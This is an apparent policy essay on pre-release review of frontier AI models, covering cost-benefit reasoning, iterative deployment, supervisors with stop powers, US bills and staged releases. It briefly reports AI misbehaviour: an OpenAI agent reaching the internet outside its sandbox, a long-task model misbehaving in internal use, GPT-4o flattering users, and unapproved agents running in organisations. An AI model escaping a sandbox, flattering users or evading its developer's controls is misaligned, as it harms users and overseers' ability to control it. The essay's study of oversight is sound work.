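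If all the harm is reversible, *I* is zero and the gain falls to 12. It would then be better to release the model and fix it later.

Now suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, or 8.4 of the 42, and the victims would bear the rest. If the developer also loses the full 40 from waiting, it will release the model without the review, even though society as a whole would be slightly better off with the review. Its managers could make this choice even if they were honest and well informed and did the arithmetic correctly. They would accept a delay of about six days at most.

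A small change in the estimated chance of a flaw can also reverse the result. If the chance is 4% rather than 5%, the gain is 33.6 and the review is no longer worthwhile. Two careful people could easily disagree by one percentage point, and a manager who wants to launch has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Harm that develops slowly changes the calculation in two opposite ways. If the flaw takes a year to discover rather than eight weeks, the possible harm rises to 3,600 and the gain from review rises to 108. But a four-week review is much less likely to catch a harm that takes months to develop. If its chance of doing so is only 10%, the gain drops to 18, and the delay isn't worthwhile. A review of a companion chatbot could therefore be badly needed and still fail this test, because four weeks is probably too short to reveal the harm.

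The formula omits some gains and losses. It assumes that the company can fix any problem it finds without further delay, and it adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a small convenience for millions of users can outweigh a serious injury to a few. An ethical reviewer might reject that exchange whatever the total.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI was once much more cautious with its models. It initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it then expected AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, the company could only practise for that jump by being unusually careful with weak systems. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach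 it calls iterative deployment.

The same document, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that gradual releases also give society time to understand AI and adapt to it. If companies kept every model to themselves for five years, the first one the public used would be much more powerful, and people would have no experience of its faults and no laws or habits for dealing with them. It is also better to find a flaw now, because it can do less damage in today's model than in a stronger successor.

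Releasing in stages strengthens this argument, because a flaw that the tests missed affects few people at first. The company can discover its mistakes early and correct them easily, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that companies do learn from how their models behave in use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model designed to work on long tasks had misbehaved while staff were using it. The company paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. When it improved the model's results on those tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations similarly depends on having released earlier models. People who want better reviews before release therefore have a reason to want some use as well, since incidents during use can become tests for later reviews.

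Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of its approach would favour releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The worked example supports his concern about the standard of proof, since a 5% chance of a serious flaw was enough to justify a four-week delay when some of the harm was irreversible. OpenAI was stricter with Astra, tightening its controls when Critical-level hacking ability was only a possibility.

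Learning from use fails when the first mistake is too serious or when the developer can't withdraw the model, as with open weights. In these cases the company may learn a great deal, but too late to protect the people harmed. Nobody should wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model can help with one, and a death is irreversible even if the company withdraws the model the same day.

A limited release also shows how a system will affect later users only if the early users resemble them. A release to cybersecurity experts may reveal a good deal about hacking but nothing about how the system affects lonely fifteen-year-olds. Even a general release teaches a company little about loneliness unless it measures users' wellbeing, and message counts don't measure that. OpenAI later introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and features to encourage healthy use. The company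 may well have learned from experience, but teenagers had already been using ChatGPT for years.

A company also needs enough time between models to use what it has learned. If a study of how a chatbot affects its users takes six months and a replacement comes out after two, the study will describe a product that most people have stopped using. Some findings may still apply to the new model, but someone would have to check which ones.

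Finally, the argument depends on each model being fairly similar to the last. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI treats AI at around today's level as something that should spread widely with little extra regulation, but accepts that superintelligence might develop too quickly for society to adapt in the "normal way". It is hard to know when AI has moved from the first stage to the second. Astra was the first OpenAI model at the Critical level, so there was no earlier release at that level to learn from.

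## Ways to bring review forward

When a first mistake could be irreversible, someone has to review the model while its developer can still hold it back. Companies could publish who makes each decision and how long the checking took, or give an independent supervisor the power to stop a launch. Congress could make review compulsory. A company could also widen access in stages, under conditions it sets before any customer has access.

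### Publishing who decides

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to begin by publishing information about their decisions. One company can do this without waiting for its competitors, slowing down, or revealing how its models work. Contracts and laws that can stop a release would come later.

The company would record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would include who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that junior employees could object more safely. A launch follows perhaps hundreds of smaller decisions, so the company would also record choices such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

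For the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, a record like this would have shown who at OpenAI heard that some expert testers found the model slightly off, and what that person replied. After a serious failure, a public review would examine whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing. Reviewers would not blame anyone for a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because managers who feared blame would choose whatever was easiest to defend.

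AI agents would need an entry too, with a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. The paper cites a survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. It advises treating the figure as rough.

These records would help customers, investors and journalists, but none of them could use a record to stop a launch. The main drawback for the company is legal. California's lawsuit already relies on OpenAI's own count of more than 80 incidents, and a record naming an executive who overrode a written warning would help a plaintiff even more. A company could protect itself by keeping the real arguments out of the record, or by adding an objection after the launch.

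There is little evidence that the records would change decisions. The paper lists 50 older mechanisms, from juries to bank stress tests, but presents them as illustrations rather than proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted such review. Companies can also fall short of voluntary promises to publish, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

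### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish two times for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They don't call the second measure "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete, even when the review is.

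The paper rejects the ratio of review time to build time as a measure of safety, because a short review can be better than a long one. Suppose two companies each build a model in six months, and one checks it in six weeks while the other takes six months. The second company's review isn't necessarily more careful, since its reviewers may have spent most of that time waiting for access or running the wrong tests. There is also no reason why a model should become safe once the two times are equal. And a company could change its ratio without changing its work, by counting from a different day.

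The paper focuses more on "review debt", which a company builds up when it trains or releases a new generation before properly assessing the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one. To limit this debt, the company would publish a rule in advance about what it must finish before the next step. Comparing the two times would show whether checking was falling behind, and the rule would determine when the company had to wait.

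Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in January and starts a six-month study of whether teenagers who use it heavily see less of their friends. It releases a replacement in March and another in May, each after a two-week review that finishes on time. The ratio of review time to time between releases stays the same, but by May the company has released three models with the same question unanswered. A rule that required an answer before the next release would have stopped the March launch.

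A company could evade this by leaving awkward questions out of the rule, or by formally accepting an uncertainty instead of resolving it, which the paper allows. Someone outside the company therefore has to define what counts as a complete review. The paper proposes an independent body, which does not exist yet, of five to seven named people, none of them from a company or fund it judges. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its money.

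### A supervisor who can stop a release

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can look and report. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding and the power to halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing

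The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Concerns would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

Giving a supervisor on duty clear authority over agents that leave a sandbox would take a real power away from executives, and it would apply during training, well before launch. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet in September, staff hesitated before stopping the run. A supervisor with that authority could have stopped it sooner.

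A mistaken stop could be very expensive. Anthropic, for example, would have to keep paying for rented computers even if a supervisor stopped the training run that needed them. The company would therefore have good reason to set the thresholds so high that they never applied, or to keep widening the exceptions for confidential material. It could also leave the contract or move the work to another country.

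The paper proposes that the stops become binding only once an agreed number of companies have signed, so that no company has to commit alone. It also calls for investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. That might bind a company that needs their money, but the paper concedes that only a law could bind an unwilling one.

### Is bank supervision a good model?

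Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision relies on features missing from Anthropic's plan. A bank cannot cut off a supervisor's funding over a disagreement, because the money comes from the state or a levy. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw the bank's licence. As a substitute for the levy, they propose a fund that all participating companies pay into.

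The history of banking suggests that supervision can start without a law. New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house before the country had a central bank. If rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected it and could suspend or expel it if it failed the inspection. Expulsion was a serious penalty because a bank needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks. By contrast, an AI company that walked out of a supervision contract would keep its models and computers, and it would keep its customers unless they objected.

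A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a published minimum, but there is no equivalent number for the safety of an AI model. A supervisor who ordered a developer to stop would therefore often be defending a judgement against engineers who knew the model better. In August, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether models had crossed a warning threshold, and METR had no power to stop anything. The disagreement would have been much harder to settle if a training run had depended on the answer.

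Even a supervisor with strong powers may not use them in time. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper therefore proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

All this is harder because few people are qualified to supervise a frontier company, and many of them have worked for one or may want to later. Making supervisors wait before they can work for a company they oversaw would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would put off some good candidates.

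### Should a model need permission?

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a law under which an independent reviewer decides whether each frontier model is safe to release. This goes further than publication or supervision because a company could not release a covered model without the reviewer's approval.

The reviewer could be CAISI or a government-licensed private firm, known as an independent verification organisation. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but Sexton thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. CAISI also belongs to the department that recalled Fable 5. Sexton argues that the recall looked political, whatever the real reason, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but was treated very differently. A private reviewer would be more independent of the White House,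 but the companies it reviewed would pay it.

Medicine regulation offers a partial model for reviewing AI systems before release. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Researchers write down what counts as success before a trial begins, so the company can't change the criteria after seeing the results. An AI company could also write down its criteria before testing a system.

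But a medicine keeps the same formula for years, while a company may change a model every few weeks. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Any harm from a medicine also falls mostly on the person who takes it, so a trial of patients can reveal the harm. A trial of a model's users would not reveal whether one of them might use the model to attack a hospital's computers.

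The Food and Drug Administration's pace would also be a poor fit. Sexton warns that agencies like it can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The memo therefore proposes time limits on decisions, but it does not specify how long they should be or what happens if the reviewer misses one. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models be released without review, and if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a model by being slow.

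### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress?

The bills and drafts before Congress stop short of Sexton's proposal, or leave the main choice open. The table compares them with it.

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who may block a model? | What must they show? | What if time runs out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton's memo | CAISI or a licensed private firm | The reviewer | That the model is not safe to release | Not specified |
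| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The company, plus a licensed private firm at the largest companies | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses and the model can return |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe; details unsettled | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm | The model stays available unless the judge acts |

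The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has no approval step. Companies would publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, much as they do in California. The largest companies would also have to hire a licensed private firm to assess their safety work. The firm would report at least every six months and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

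The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during training. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last at most 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show it the evidence and prove that it was adequate. To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary would need a written finding and a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

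Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. A company could release a dangerous model if nobody raised the alarm in time.

The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic some protection in the dispute over Fable 5, because the Commerce Department would have needed to show a risk on this scale. The flaw that Amazon found probably did not meet that standard, if Anthropic's tests were right. But courts could not have reviewed the first order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary issued a final one. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the first order alone could have covered the whole episode. During that time, the secretary could have chosen the official who heard the company's objections.

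The bill would also stop other officials, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try export controls again for a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a risk of harm on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that neither the Commerce Department nor any other agency could suspend a model by itself, even after the department found such a risk.

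A judge is a better safeguard against favouritism than a political appointee, but the model would stay online while the government prepared its case. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this rule after losing two models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A better compromise might be a short emergency order that a court could review within days.

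The FRONTIER Act also only partly addresses secrecy. The secretary would have to tell Congress about any order within three days and publish final orders with an explanation for anything removed, but a first order could remain unpublished.

### Senate proposals for earlier access

In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also require companies to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, but the negotiators had not agreed who would run the tests and had not published the bill's text.

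Senator Mark Warner's July bill focuses on giving the government early access to models. It would make government testing of the most advanced models compulsory, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that companies would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. That minimum, like California's maximum, is too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

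Another Senate bill would have given the government 45 days of access before release, but opponents blocked it on 29 September. The shorter period of 21 days is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. Forty-five days would give testers time to design a new experiment and repeat it, but companies would have to wait longer even when a model turned out to be harmless.

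### Which companies and harms would the bills miss?

The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This partly addresses the worry that regulation favours large firms, since a start-up would not have to pay for an assessor. But no licensed outsider would be monitoring a small company with a dangerous model, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order.

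The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a company that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power might escape the law. The U.S. Senate (2026) text from Warner instead covers models that are good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is harder to evade but leaves more room for argument, because someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies.

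Finding enough assessors could take time. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire one would begin no sooner than a year after the Commerce Department licenses a firm with capacity for the work, and government auditors would report annually on whether there were enough firms. Licensed firms would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. That immunity might persuade more firms to do the work. But it would also remove one reason to do it carefully, though the threat of losing their licence would remain.

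The bill would handle incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face better than California's law does. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the company 72 hours to report it.

No American review would affect the weights of a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Companies can fairly complain that a foreign rival might gain customers during a review, and the complaint gets stronger as the review gets longer. Whether review comes before release matters more for an American open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a major change that requires a new report, but the report can appear on the same day as the weights, which is too late for readers to object before the release.

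Two other bills came closer to ethical review than these plans for blocking a model, none of which is designed for harms such as a chatbot making teenagers lonelier. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes an Energy Department programme that would track risks to civil liberties and workers as well as national security. Developers would have to send the programme information before deployment.

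A Utah bill would have made large developers publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that children were likely to access. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

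The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

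The original bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, although states could still protect children. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only weaker state laws, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. If that version passed, California and New York could keep stricter rules.

Some Democrats want much more. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes, but by then the harm would have begun.

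### Setting the conditions for a wider release

Sexton also proposes a tiered release, in which people who defend critical infrastructure get a model before the public does. Companies already do something like this, but they rarely publish what has to happen before more people get access. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview with no end date, and OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 after officials cleared it, without a published standard.

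A company could instead set the conditions for release before it knows the results. The example plan below is for a companion chatbot, and its numbers are invented.

| Who gets access | Condition for moving on | Reason to pause or go back |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 adult volunteers for eight weeks | Outside clinicians find no reply that encourages self-harm | One such reply |
| 300,000 adults for six months | Heavy users are no lonelier than a comparison group | A serious injury that investigators link to the chatbot |
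| 30,000 teenagers, with their parents' consent, for six months | Outside researchers find no decline in sleep or time with friends | A decline in either, or missing data |
| General release | None, but the monitoring continues | Any of the problems above |

The early groups need to be fairly large because serious harms may be rare. If nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If none of 3,000 volunteers is harmed, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 people among 10 million users. With 300,000 users, the upper limit falls to one in 100,000, or 100 people among 10 million. The calculation assumes that the company notices every case and that early users resemble later ones, which is why the plan includes a separate study of teenagers.

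The company would keep the power to launch but give up some freedom to change its mind. If outside researchers checked the conditions, they would gain a limited power to hold the chatbot at its current stage. A missing result would also keep the chatbot at that stage, so the company couldn't move ahead by failing to collect the data.

This plan would take more than a year, and by then the company might have replaced the underlying model. To avoid selling a different chatbot from the one it studied, the company would have to decide beforehand which changes would send the chatbot back to an earlier stage. For example, a new voice might require checking again how attached teenagers become to the chatbot, but a correction to the billing page would not.

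A staged release gives up less than a complete delay because early users benefit from the model and some pay for it. Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model also supports starting where a failure would do the least damage. There is less evidence from practice. Nobody has compared companies that set public conditions with companies that did not, and a limited release that passes without incident doesn't prove that a general one would have caused harm.

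Choosing the early users of a model that is good at hacking raises the problem of favouritism again. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview included large technology companies, and since July the government has reportedly had to approve the lists of early users. A small hospital may need the model's help as much as a large software company does. Public criteria for joining, with a deadline for answering applications, would make it harder to favour well-connected firms and shorten the wait for other defenders.

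Conditions for withdrawing access can be just as specific. The FRONTIER Act would let an emergency order cover only certain users or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. The order would have to state the terms for ending the restriction, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. If a flaw like the one in Fable 5 did meet the bill's standard, officials could block security-related coding until a new filter passed its tests, and let everyone else keep working.
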